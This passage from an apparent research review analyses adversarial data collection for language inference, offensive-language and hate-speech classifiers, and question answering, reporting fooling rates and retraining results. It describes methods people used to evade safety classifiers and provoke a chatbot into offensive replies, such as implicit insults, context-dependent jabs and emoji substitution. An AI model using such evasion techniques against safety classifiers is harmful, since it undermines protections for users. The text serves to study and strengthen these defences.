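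Other kinds of inference became more common. Standard inferences, which depend on features such as conjunctions, negation and comparison, rose from 18% to 27%. Lexical inferences, which depend on synonyms and antonyms, rose from 13% to 27% (31% in the paper's text). Tricky inferences, which involve wordplay, rearranged sentences or unstated implications, rose from 22% to 27%. In one of these, the passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The writer stated that "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", which was true in 2019, but the model labeled it a contradiction.

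This pattern looks like failures moving elsewhere, and a fuller count confirms it but also makes it less simple. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours labeling all 3,200 examples in the development sets, which researchers keep out of training and use for tuning and analysis. A second expert labeled 200 of them, and the two agreed on the main categories 92% of the time.

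| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (includes standard and lexical) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning from outside facts or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Numerical reasoning again falls by about half, while basic inferences rise. Tricky inferences, however, become slightly rarer instead of more common.

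The fall in numerical reasoning came from the new genres in round 3, which is a simpler explanation than migration. Williams and colleagues also break the examples down by genre, and numerical reasoning appears in 39.7% of those based on Wikipedia but only 3.5% of those based on fiction. Wikipedia articles tend to begin with dates, which writers can use in their examples. The Wikipedia figure is almost the same as the overall figures for rounds 1 and 2, when every passage came from Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia part of round 3 must also have had a rate of about 40%. Numbers stayed just as prominent in successful attacks based on the same kind of text, even though the stress tests show that the model had become much better at handling them.

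The rise in basic inferences from round 1 to round 2 is better evidence of a shift, because both rounds drew their passages from the same source. But the target model changed from BERT to RoBERTa, and RoBERTa may have had different weaknesses from BERT before it was trained on any adversarial examples.

Williams and colleagues also measured the average probability that each target assigned to the correct label. From the second target to the third, this probability on round 2 examples rose from 0.19 to 0.50 for numerical inferences, from 0.21 to 0.43 for basic ones and from 0.16 to 0.44 for tricky ones. The selection effect inflates all of these gains, but they appear in every category, so the repair was not limited to one type of inference.

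The selection effect also distorts the comparison between genres, in which Williams and colleagues describe Wikipedia as the easiest. The third target gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and 0.22 to 0.26 on examples from the other genres. Most of the Wikipedia examples came from earlier rounds and had fooled earlier targets, while every example from the other genres had fooled a member of the third group.

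### How recent models score

The three rounds stayed difficult for years. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that no model in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, not even one with 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored above 70% on round 3. It was the hardest of the five inference tests they used.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on all three rounds. The table gives average accuracy, with the RoBERTa model of Nie and colleagues for comparison.

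| Model | Average over the three rounds |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, reasoning before it answers | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning switched off | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the adversarial data | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

Grok's figure comes from only the first 400 examples of each round. The list leaves out the strongest models of that month, which may well score higher, and all but one of the models had to answer without reasoning first. A perfect score is also no longer a sensible goal because some of the labels are out of date, such as one that depends on *Toolbox Murders* being 15 years old.

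Round 3 is still the hardest for mid-sized models. In *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), the larger versions of Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 had average F1 scores across the three labels of 60% to 62% on round 3 without examples in the prompt. With examples, the best score was 66.8%, from Gemma.

The whole dataset is public, so a model might score well because it was trained on these examples. This is hard to check for most of the models, but OLMo's developers publish its training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the text used to train the previous version, OLMo 2. They found passages from more than 70% of the examples in rounds 1 and 2, but only 18 of the 719 longer statements across the three rounds. OLMo was therefore trained on much of the source material but, as far as this search shows, very few of the adversarial statements.

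After a correction for its tendency to favor one answer, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo scored 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on the three rounds, while RoBERTa scored 73.5%, 49.3% and 45.5%. OLMo roughly matched RoBERTa on round 1 and beat it by more than 11 points on the other two, apparently without having trained on the attacks. So a much larger model with broader training avoided more of these failures than RoBERTa did after training on three rounds of human attacks. But OLMo's scores also fell with each round, so the later attacks were not just exploiting peculiarities of RoBERTa.

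## Repeated attacks on offensive-language classifiers

Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 offensive messages in each of three adversarial rounds. They also collected 3,000 from people who had the same instructions but no classifier to beat, which gave them the comparison group that *Adversarial NLI* lacked.

The first target was a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each. They scored when the classifier marked a message as safe that they considered offensive. Half the time they also received a topic to write about, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, which kept the messages varied. In rounds 2 and 3, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. The harmless messages came from an existing collection of small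 talk, and two people checked each one. Dinan and colleagues describe no such check of the offensive messages.

About 18% of the standard messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the adversarial messages in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. Attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. One wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

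### What the attacks added to ordinary data

The table gives F1 on offensive messages. Every classifier also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

| Offensive messages added to training | Standard test | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 0 (target) | 0 (target) | 0 (target) |
| Standard, 1,000 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Standard, 2,000 | 85.8 | 69.3 | 26.4 | 17.1 |
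| Standard, 3,000 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0 (target) | 32.1 |
| Adversarial, rounds 1 and 2 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 (target) |
| Adversarial, rounds 1 to 3 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

Most of the adversarial scores are hard to interpret. The zeros are by design, and most of the high scores come from classifiers that trained on messages from the same round. The only score that avoids both problems is the round 1 classifier's 32.1 on round 3 messages, which it had not trained on and which nobody wrote to fool it. The three classifiers trained on standard data scored between 12.3 and 17.1 on the same messages.

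The round 3 test has 100 offensive messages. The classifier trained on one adversarial round caught 22 of them. The other three caught 7, 10 and 8, even though the one that caught 8 had trained on three times as many messages. The test also put the adversarial classifier at a disadvantage, because the round 3 attackers had to fool a newer classifier that shared its round 1 training data. Although the size of the gap is uncertain with so few messages, some of what the classifier learned from the first attacks helped it against attacks two rounds later, but it still missed most of them.

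On round 1, the classifier trained on 3,000 standard messages scored 68.6, almost as high as the 71.8 scored by the one trained on 1,000 adversarial messages. Much of the original weakness therefore seems to have come from training only on Wikipedia comments, and any offensive chat messages would have helped. The standard classifiers did far worse on rounds 2 and 3, which Dinan and colleagues take as a clear sign that a classifier needs adversarial data to withstand attack. But part of the reason is that the attackers in those rounds already had to get past a classifier trained on chat messages.

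The classifiers also learned to recognize ordinary insults from the adversarial messages, although those messages contained hardly any swearing. On the standard test, training on one or two rounds of attacks worked about as well as training on the same number of standard messages. Adding a third round lowered the score from 85.3 to 83.7, while adding a third batch of standard messages raised it from 85.8 to 88.0.

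### How the attackers fared

In Dinan and colleagues' study, attackers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the original classifier, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. When the attackers then wrote messages inside a conversation, their average went back up to 2.89.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages that passed the original classifier | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 94.5% |
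| Messages that passed the newest classifier | 74.3% | 31.7% | 19.1% | 78.2% |
| Messages that passed both | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% |

The rule that a message had to fool both classifiers had almost no effect on the decline in the success rate over the first three rounds. In rounds 2 and 3, fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original one. Without the rule, the success rate in round 3 would have been 19.1% instead of 18.3%.

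The attackers didn't get worse either. Their round 3 messages would have fooled the original classifier 83.2% of the time, more often than their round 1 messages did. This is better evidence than the falling fooling rates reported by Nie and colleagues, because both classifiers judged the same messages. It shows that the retrained classifier was much harder to fool with a single message. It doesn't show that the data had to be adversarial, since nobody attacked a classifier trained on the standard messages. A classifier that flagged more messages, offensive or not, would also have been harder to fool.

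### Moving the attack into a conversation

For the fourth collection, workers saw part of a chat between two people and wrote the next message, which had to get past the classifier trained on all three earlier rounds. In one chat, a person mentioned loving to read, and the worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply is insulting only in context, and the classifier had been trained to judge messages in isolation.

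Attacks became much easier in the conversation setting, but the two measures of the attackers' success differ on how much. The share of successful messages rose enough to undo all of the progress since round 1, while the score rose enough to undo a little under half. In the earlier rounds, the two measures roughly matched. At round 1's success rate of 74.3% per try, a worker with two tries would fail at both about 7% of the time (0.257 × 0.257) and should average about 4.7 points out of 5, close to the actual 4.56. The same calculation gives 2.6 for round 2 and 1.7 for round 3, also close to the actual scores. In the conversation setting, a success rate of 76.8% should have produced about 4.7 points, but the reported score is 2.89, which would fit a success rate of about 35%. Dinan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

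Almost all of the retrained classifier's failures in conversations existed before retraining, and attackers exposed them once they could look for them in that setting. The original classifier let through 94.5% of the messages written in conversations, and it caught only 1.4% that the retrained classifier missed.

More data of the same kind would probably not have been enough to fix the classifiers. Dinan and colleagues trained new ones on 3,000 of the conversational attacks. A BERT classifier given only the final message reached an F1 of 59.0, while one also given the earlier messages, marked off from the final one, reached 66.4.

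*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) made the setting closer to real chatbot use. Workers tried to provoke a bot into saying something offensive during a conversation of 14 messages, counting both sides. Three other people then checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations contain almost 79,000 messages, about 40% of them offensive, including many written by the workers.

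Training on the earlier attacks prepared classifiers poorly for the conversations with bots. Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the Wikipedia comments and all the single messages from the earlier study. These scored between 80 and 86 on that study's adversarial test but only about 61 on the conversations. Adding the new conversations to the training data raised the score on the conversations to 80.8. It lowered scores on the older tests by one or two points, compared with a classifier of the same size trained without them.

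Xu and colleagues credit most of this improvement to the adversarial nature of the data, because a classifier that saw only the last message of each conversation still scored 78.3. That comparison rules out context as the main cause. But the new training data resembled the test data in other ways, such as containing messages written by bots, and the researchers had no ordinary conversations with bots to use as a control. The improvement may therefore come mainly from training on text similar to the test data, rather than from its being adversarial.

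They also used the classifiers to protect a chatbot called BlenderBot, which changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged a message. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same work, reports how often the bot replied safely in 180 stored adversarial conversations. It did so 55.0% of the time without a classifier, 87.2% with one trained on the earlier data and 94.4% with one also trained on the new conversations. The comparison favors the final system, because thirty of the conversations came from workers who had attacked the bot while the classifier trained only on the earlier data was protecting it, and none came from attacks on the final system.

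Stored tests also leave out what attackers learn as they go. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, or roughly fivefold between the bot's first reply and its last. The odds also rose by about 4% with each task a worker had completed. The researchers think workers were discovering the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to. If so, a fooling rate based on two tries is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps going will succeed, which is one reason Ziegler and colleagues timed the attacks on their injury classifier.

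### More false alarms on Wikipedia comments

Dinan and colleagues also tested each classifier on Wikipedia comments that it had not trained on. Unlike the attacks, these comments were posted on a real website.

| Offensive messages added to training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| Standard, 3,000 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
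| Adversarial, rounds 1 and 2 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial, rounds 1 to 3 | 71.4 | 86.1 | 78.0 |

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 comments are offensive. After three adversarial rounds, the classifier catches about 86 of them, up from 82, but it also wrongly flags about 35 harmless comments, up from 14. Training on an equal amount of standard data raises false alarms only to about 18. Most of the extra false alarms therefore come from something specific to the adversarial training, which makes them induced failures.

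One likely cause is that the harmless messages added alongside the attacks were small talk. Nobody wrote harmless messages that used negation or figures of speech the way the attackers did, so the classifier may have learned to treat those features as signs of offense. Over-refusal in language models may arise in a similar way.

The lower precision on Wikipedia could also come from the choice of threshold, which would be easier to fix. A classifier gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold, which Dinan and colleagues set to get the best F1 on the adversarial validation data. A threshold low enough to catch subtle attacks will flag more of everything else. If this is the cause, developers could recover some of the lost precision by choosing a different threshold for Wikipedia, without retraining. The published scores don't separate the two causes.

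Training on adversarial data doesn't always increase false alarms. In ordinary, friendly conversations, BlenderBot changed the subject in 2.6% of its replies with a classifier trained on the earlier data, and in 0.3% with one also trained on adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues had labeled about 60% of the messages in the adversarial conversations as safe, and training on these harmless messages may have helped. But the rate was also 0.3% with a third classifier, which was trained on automatically labeled chat and Reddit text instead of the adversarial conversations.

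### Four rounds with harmless counterparts

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators attack a hate speech classifier with either hateful text that it would pass or harmless text that it would flag. The classifier was a RoBERTa model initially trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. The annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds.

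The researchers changed the instructions across rounds. In round 1, annotators relied on their own ideas. In round 2, they worked from a list of 22 prompts, which included rhetorical questions, deliberate misspellings and harmless uses of words that can also refer to a group, such as "black" for the color of a cat. In rounds 3 and 4, they took inspiration from real hateful posts.

From round 2 onward, half of the entries were label-flipping edits. An annotator took an existing entry and changed as little as possible to reverse its label, for example by replacing an ethnic group with "the local council". The two versions share most of their words, so a classifier can't label both correctly from those words alone.

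| Fooling rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures, but only the version above, from its table, is consistent with the overall rate in round 1.)

The overall rate at which entries fooled the classifier fell by half. But after round 2, all of the improvement was on harmless entries, and hateful ones fooled the classifier slightly more often in round 4 than in round 2. The annotators had turned to subtler material. Implicit abuse, which Vidgen and colleagues call "animosity", grew from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4, when it fooled the classifier 44.5% of the time. Open threats fooled it only about 18% of the time throughout. The rates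 also don't measure only deliberate attacks, since they seem to include the edits, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's answers.

The test sets are more informative because they include entries that the classifier got right as well as those it got wrong. The classifier attacked in a round therefore doesn't automatically score zero on that round's test set. Each score below is the average of the F1 for hateful entries and the F1 for harmless ones.

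| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 alone | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

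Adding the round 1 data doubled the score on round 1 and helped on round 2, but it did nothing for round 4 and lowered the score on round 3. The classifier therefore improved almost only on attacks close to those it had been trained on. The round 2 data helped more broadly, raising the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points each before any entries from those rounds were used in training. Adding the round 3 data then brought almost no further improvement.

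The last two rows compare training sets of similar size. A classifier trained only on round 1 did about as well as chance on the two later rounds. One trained only on round 2 scored within two points of the classifier trained on the public datasets and three rounds, which had about 50 times as much training data.

Annotators tried to fool a model in both rounds, so that can't explain the difference between them. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues introduced the prompts and the label-flipping edits. The share of hateful entries also fell from 65% to 50%, and the annotators had more experience and a stronger classifier to attack. Half of the round 2 entries were edits that people made without feedback from the classifier. No comparison group wrote from the same prompts and made the same edits without a model to fool, and such a group might have produced equally useful data.

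Results were similar on HateCheck, an outside test whose 3,728 short entries cover 29 specific abilities, such as recognizing when someone quotes hate speech to condemn it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the one trained on three rounds. After round 1, the classifier was right on 91% of the hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones. It raised more false alarms than the original classifier, as in the earlier results. By the last version, accuracy on harmless entries had reached 93%. The timing fits the idea that harmless counterparts prevent false alarms, but the prompts may also have helped, since they arrived in the same round and more than half of them called for harmless text.

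Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck is not fully independent of their data. Their prompts exploit many of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and 21 entries appear in both datasets, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. A high HateCheck score shows only that a classifier lacks those particular weaknesses.

Some of the improvement depended on who had written the entries. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues first tested on entries by writers who also appeared in the training data, and scores were high. When they held some writers out of training, performance "dropped substantially", though they give no figure. In their later results, the classifier trained on two rounds scored 85.0 on round 2 entries by writers in its training data and 77.1 on the test set, where about half of the entries came from writers it had not trained on. If those entries account for the whole gap, the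 classifier scored roughly 16 points lower on them. Rounds 3 and 4 show no such gap. In round 2 some writers had reused sentence templates and changed only the group they named, a practice that was banned afterward.

### A new kind of input

After four rounds the classifier was much harder to fool with words, but its training data contained few emoji. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) added three more rounds in which every entry had to contain at least one emoji. Ten annotators wrote 5,912 entries in three weeks, and half were again label-flipping edits.

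In the first emoji round, the fooling rate jumped by 35 percentage points to more than 60%, higher than in the first round of word-only attacks. Four rounds of training on earlier attacks had given the model almost no protection against emoji. A weaker design is an unlikely explanation, because this round used DeBERTa, a newer type of model, trained on all the earlier data.

Kirk and colleagues measured the problem with 3,930 short test statements. The classifier recognized nearly all hateful statements written in plain words. Its accuracy was only 33% when an emoji replaced the name of the group, and 3% when emoji replaced both the group's name and either the threat or the insult. Like the failures in conversations, these were exposed failures, because the earlier training had included so few emoji.

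One round fixed most of these failures. With about 2,000 new examples, F1 on the emoji test sets rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on the earlier text-only sets barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Accuracy on statements with an emoji in place of the group's name rose to 83%, and the fooling rate fell by 24 points.

The next two rounds lowered the fooling rate by only one more point, so more than a third of attempts still succeeded, and F1 on the emoji tests slipped to 0.76. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the gains "quickly saturate". They also note that annotators can run out of ideas and begin to write unrealistic or easy entries, in which case a stable fooling rate may hide a real change in the classifier.

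The retrained classifiers did slightly worse than the old one on hateful statements that ended with a cheerful emoji. The old classifier had caught these because it ignored the emoji, which also led it to flag kind statements about the same groups. An older fault also remained after all three rounds. More than half the time, the classifiers from the first two rounds of retraining still flagged as hateful a neutral sentence that merely mentioned a new manager's identity, such as being a woman or a Muslim.

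## Randomized and equal-size comparisons in question answering

The most careful comparisons of adversarial and standard data come from question answering. Two research teams randomly assigned some writers to try to fool a model and others to write questions without one, so any consistent difference between the two sets of questions should come from how people wrote them. The teams reached opposite conclusions about whether training on adversarial questions helps a model handle unfamiliar material.

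### Targets of increasing strength

Before either experiment, Bartolo and colleagues compared adversarial questions with SQuAD questions, though without random assignment. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models they had trained on SQuAD. The weakest was BiDAF, which predates large pretrained models, and the others were BERT and RoBERTa. Writers earned $2 for composing up to five questions that beat the model. They succeeded on 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

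The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models on 10,000 questions from each collection, or on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores. The last two columns are for DROP and Natural Questions, which are tests from other teams. DROP's question writers also had to beat a BiDAF model, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
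|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

RoBERTa scored higher when trained on questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly than when trained on SQuAD, on every test except SQuAD itself, where it scored 2.8 points lower. The comparison on the three adversarial tests is slightly unfair to SQuAD training, because those tests consist of questions that a model trained on SQuAD got wrong. Natural Questions is a better test because nobody wrote its questions to fool a model. On that test, training on the adversarial questions instead of SQuAD raised RoBERTa's score by 4.1 points and BERT's by 1.6.

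The benefit shrank as the model that the questions were written to beat got stronger. A new RoBERTa trained on the questions that beat RoBERTa scored 10.7 points lower on SQuAD, and 1.2 points lower on Natural Questions, than one trained on SQuAD's own questions. In the same comparison, BERT scored 5.8 points lower on Natural Questions. Even when tested on questions that beat BERT, RoBERTa did slightly better after training on questions that beat BiDAF than after training on questions that beat BERT.

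Questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, were the most useful ones here for training BERT and RoBERTa, although research on active learning had given reason to fear that data collected with one model would suit other models poorly. BiDAF itself did not benefit from training on these questions. Its F1 on the BiDAF test was 11.6 after training on them and 15.7 after training on SQuAD.

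Bartolo and colleagues suggest that questions written against a model differ more from ordinary ones when the model is stronger. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, 42% of Natural Questions and 8% of the questions that BiDAF got wrong. Questions written against stronger models more often required outside knowledge or a chain of several facts. The results on DROP also seem to depend on the kinds of question in each collection. About 60% of DROP questions require a comparison, compared with 11% of the questions that BiDAF got wrong, 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa.

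Bad labels may be another reason for the decline. The people who checked the validation and test questions could not find the writer's answer for 12% of the BiDAF questions and 17% of the RoBERTa questions. The researchers removed these, but they did not check the training questions one by one. Training sets collected against stronger models therefore probably contain more questions with wrong or unclear answers.

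### The same model with another random seed

A question enters one of these collections because one particular copy of a model answered it wrongly. To see how much depends on the copy, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target model on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of their test questions exactly right. The retrained copies answered 11.6% of them exactly right for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

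When the researchers added the RoBERTa collection to the full SQuAD training set, RoBERTa's exact match on the questions it had previously failed rose from zero to 34.7%. Retraining on the old data with a new seed would have produced nearly half of that rise, so the added data can't be credited with all of it. A change of seed also makes a difference on adversarial questions about images. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the target model scored 10.3% on such questions, while a model of the same design with another seed scored 26.6%.

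### Assigning the writers at random

Comparisons with SQuAD are weakened because different people wrote the two sets of questions years apart. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a newer model that did slightly better on the task), and the third wrote questions with no model present.

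All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each consisting of the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions per passage for a base payment of 75 cents. Writers in the two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The standard group had no bonus. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of seeing a model's answers and being paid extra to fool it.

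Each group produced about 50,000 questions. To make training sets of equal size, the researchers used every passage with at least one question that had fooled BERT. If three of a passage's five questions had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. The second set received three random questions written to fool BERT on the same passage, whether or not they had succeeded, and the third received three random standard questions on it. Each passage therefore contributed the same number of questions to all three sets, which have about 11,300 training questions each. The same procedure for ELECTRA produced three sets of about 14,600.

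The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and averaged the scores. The table shows exact match for BERT and RoBERTa after training on the sets built around BERT. "Fooled" refers to questions that fooled BERT, "random" to a random sample of questions by people trying to fool it, and "standard" to questions by the group without a model. The first three tests are the collections of Bartolo and colleagues. The other twelve come from existing out-of-domain datasets, and the last row gives their average.

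| Test | BERT, fooled | BERT, random | BERT, standard | RoBERTa, fooled | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat BiDAF | 25.1 | 29.6 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Beat BERT | 14.6 | 16.4 | 14.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
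| DuoRC (film plots) | 20.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA (news) | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| RACE (school exams) | 15.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Relation Extraction | 51.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
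| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TextbookQA (textbooks) | 16.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average of the last twelve | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

RoBERTa became better at answering other people's adversarial questions. It scored 6 to 10 points higher on the first three tests when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on standard ones. BERT gained only about two points on the test questions that had fooled RoBERTa, gained less than one on those that had fooled BERT, and lost five on those that had fooled BiDAF.

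Standard questions were usually better training data for unfamiliar material. Kaushik and colleagues report that BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets when trained on standard questions rather than adversarial ones. The advantage over questions that had fooled BERT is more than 10 points on seven datasets in their table, although they count six in the text. RoBERTa lost less from adversarial training, about six points on average. The adversarial questions helped with similar attacks but seem to have taught the models less about everything else.

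DROP is the main exception. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on random questions from the adversarial writers, and 24.4% after training on standard questions. An improvement on DROP is not surprising, because DROP is itself adversarial. But much of the gap comes from an unusually low score with the standard questions. RoBERTa reached 34.7% after training on 11,300 non-adversarial questions from the existing dataset that the researchers had used to train their target models.

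The sets built around ELECTRA gave smaller differences in the same direction. RoBERTa averaged 43.4% over the twelve datasets after training on successful attacks, 45.0% with random adversarial questions and 45.6% with standard ones. BERT's scores are harder to trust because it averaged 33.2% with the smaller standard set but only about 17% with the larger one, although both came from the same pool of questions. Kaushik and colleagues don't explain this drop, and RoBERTa doesn't show one. Each experiment still compares like with like, but the size of BERT's losses may depend on how its training went as well as on the questions.

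### How the bonus changed the questions

Writers facing BERT asked fewer questions about dates and more that required numerical reasoning, while those facing ELECTRA only asked fewer about dates. Among 1,456 questions of each type, 223 standard questions concerned dates, compared with 157 randomly chosen adversarial questions and 86 that fooled ELECTRA. In samples of 100 of each type, the numbers requiring numerical reasoning were 10, 9 and 8, respectively. The choice of model evidently affected which questions people wrote, even though the instructions and pay were the same.

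Questions beginning with "what" became more common when writers tried to fool either model. In the BERT experiment, they made up 416 of 1,130 standard questions, 492 of the randomly sampled adversarial questions and 587 of the adversarial questions that fooled the model. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159 across the same three sets. As with dates, part of each change came from the writers' choices and part from keeping only the questions that fooled the model.

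Some writers also looked for shortcuts. The instructions forbade questions about the structure of the passage, but one worker asked which number was one digit less than the largest number in the text. The checks removed most, but not all, of these questions. Kaushik and colleagues think a bonus for each question that fools the model encourages people to write such questions quickly, which skews the training data. They suggest having writers edit an existing question instead of writing one from scratch. Vidgen and colleagues did something similar with edits to hateful text that flipped its label.

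### Whether the attempt or the success matters

The results of Kaushik and colleagues support keeping failed attempts when collecting adversarial data. In the BERT experiment, models trained on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions, including failed attempts, did better on all twelve out-of-domain datasets than models trained only on the successful questions. This held for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT trained on the random set also did slightly better on new questions that had fooled BERT (37.7% against 34.4%), although that difference is within the variation between training runs.

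Around two-thirds of the questions in the random set had probably fooled BERT too, since the training sets have an average of 3.3 questions per passage out of the five written for each. Replacing about a third of the questions that fooled BERT with ones that didn't was apparently enough to raise its out-of-domain average from 23.4% to 30.2%.

One reason may be that the questions that failed to fool the model restore some variety, including topics the model already handled well. Another may be mislabeled questions, which are more common among the successful attacks. Suppose people write 100 questions and highlight the wrong answer to five of them. A good model's answers will usually differ from those five, so they count as successful attacks. If the model also fails on 20 questions with correct labels, a fifth of the successful attacks have wrong labels, compared with a twentieth of all the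 questions. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about 20% of the questions and discarded everything by writers whose error rate reached 20%, which would leave many isolated mistakes.

Nie and colleagues found the opposite in language inference, but only the successful attacks in their comparison had verified labels, and they tested only on successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues sampled both kinds of question from the same loosely checked pool and tested mostly on datasets that weren't collected to fool a model. The difference in checking could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. It also suggests that developers who want to train only on successful attacks need to verify every label.

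Keeping only the successes is also expensive. Writing questions against BERT for about 10,000 passages yielded roughly 13,600 successful ones. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, each success cost about 70 cents, including the bonus, compared with 15 cents for a standard question. The same money could have bought more than four times as many standard questions, so an equal-size comparison favors the successful questions.

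### A second randomized study with a different result

The best evidence that attempts to fool a model are valuable even when they fail comes from an experiment in which almost all of them failed. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to 20 ways of writing questions and collected 2,000 training questions with each. It mainly tested software that suggests questions to the writer, but workers in two of the conditions had no such help. In one, they wrote standard questions. In the other, they earned a bonus for fooling the model ELECTRA and could submit questions whether or not they succeeded.

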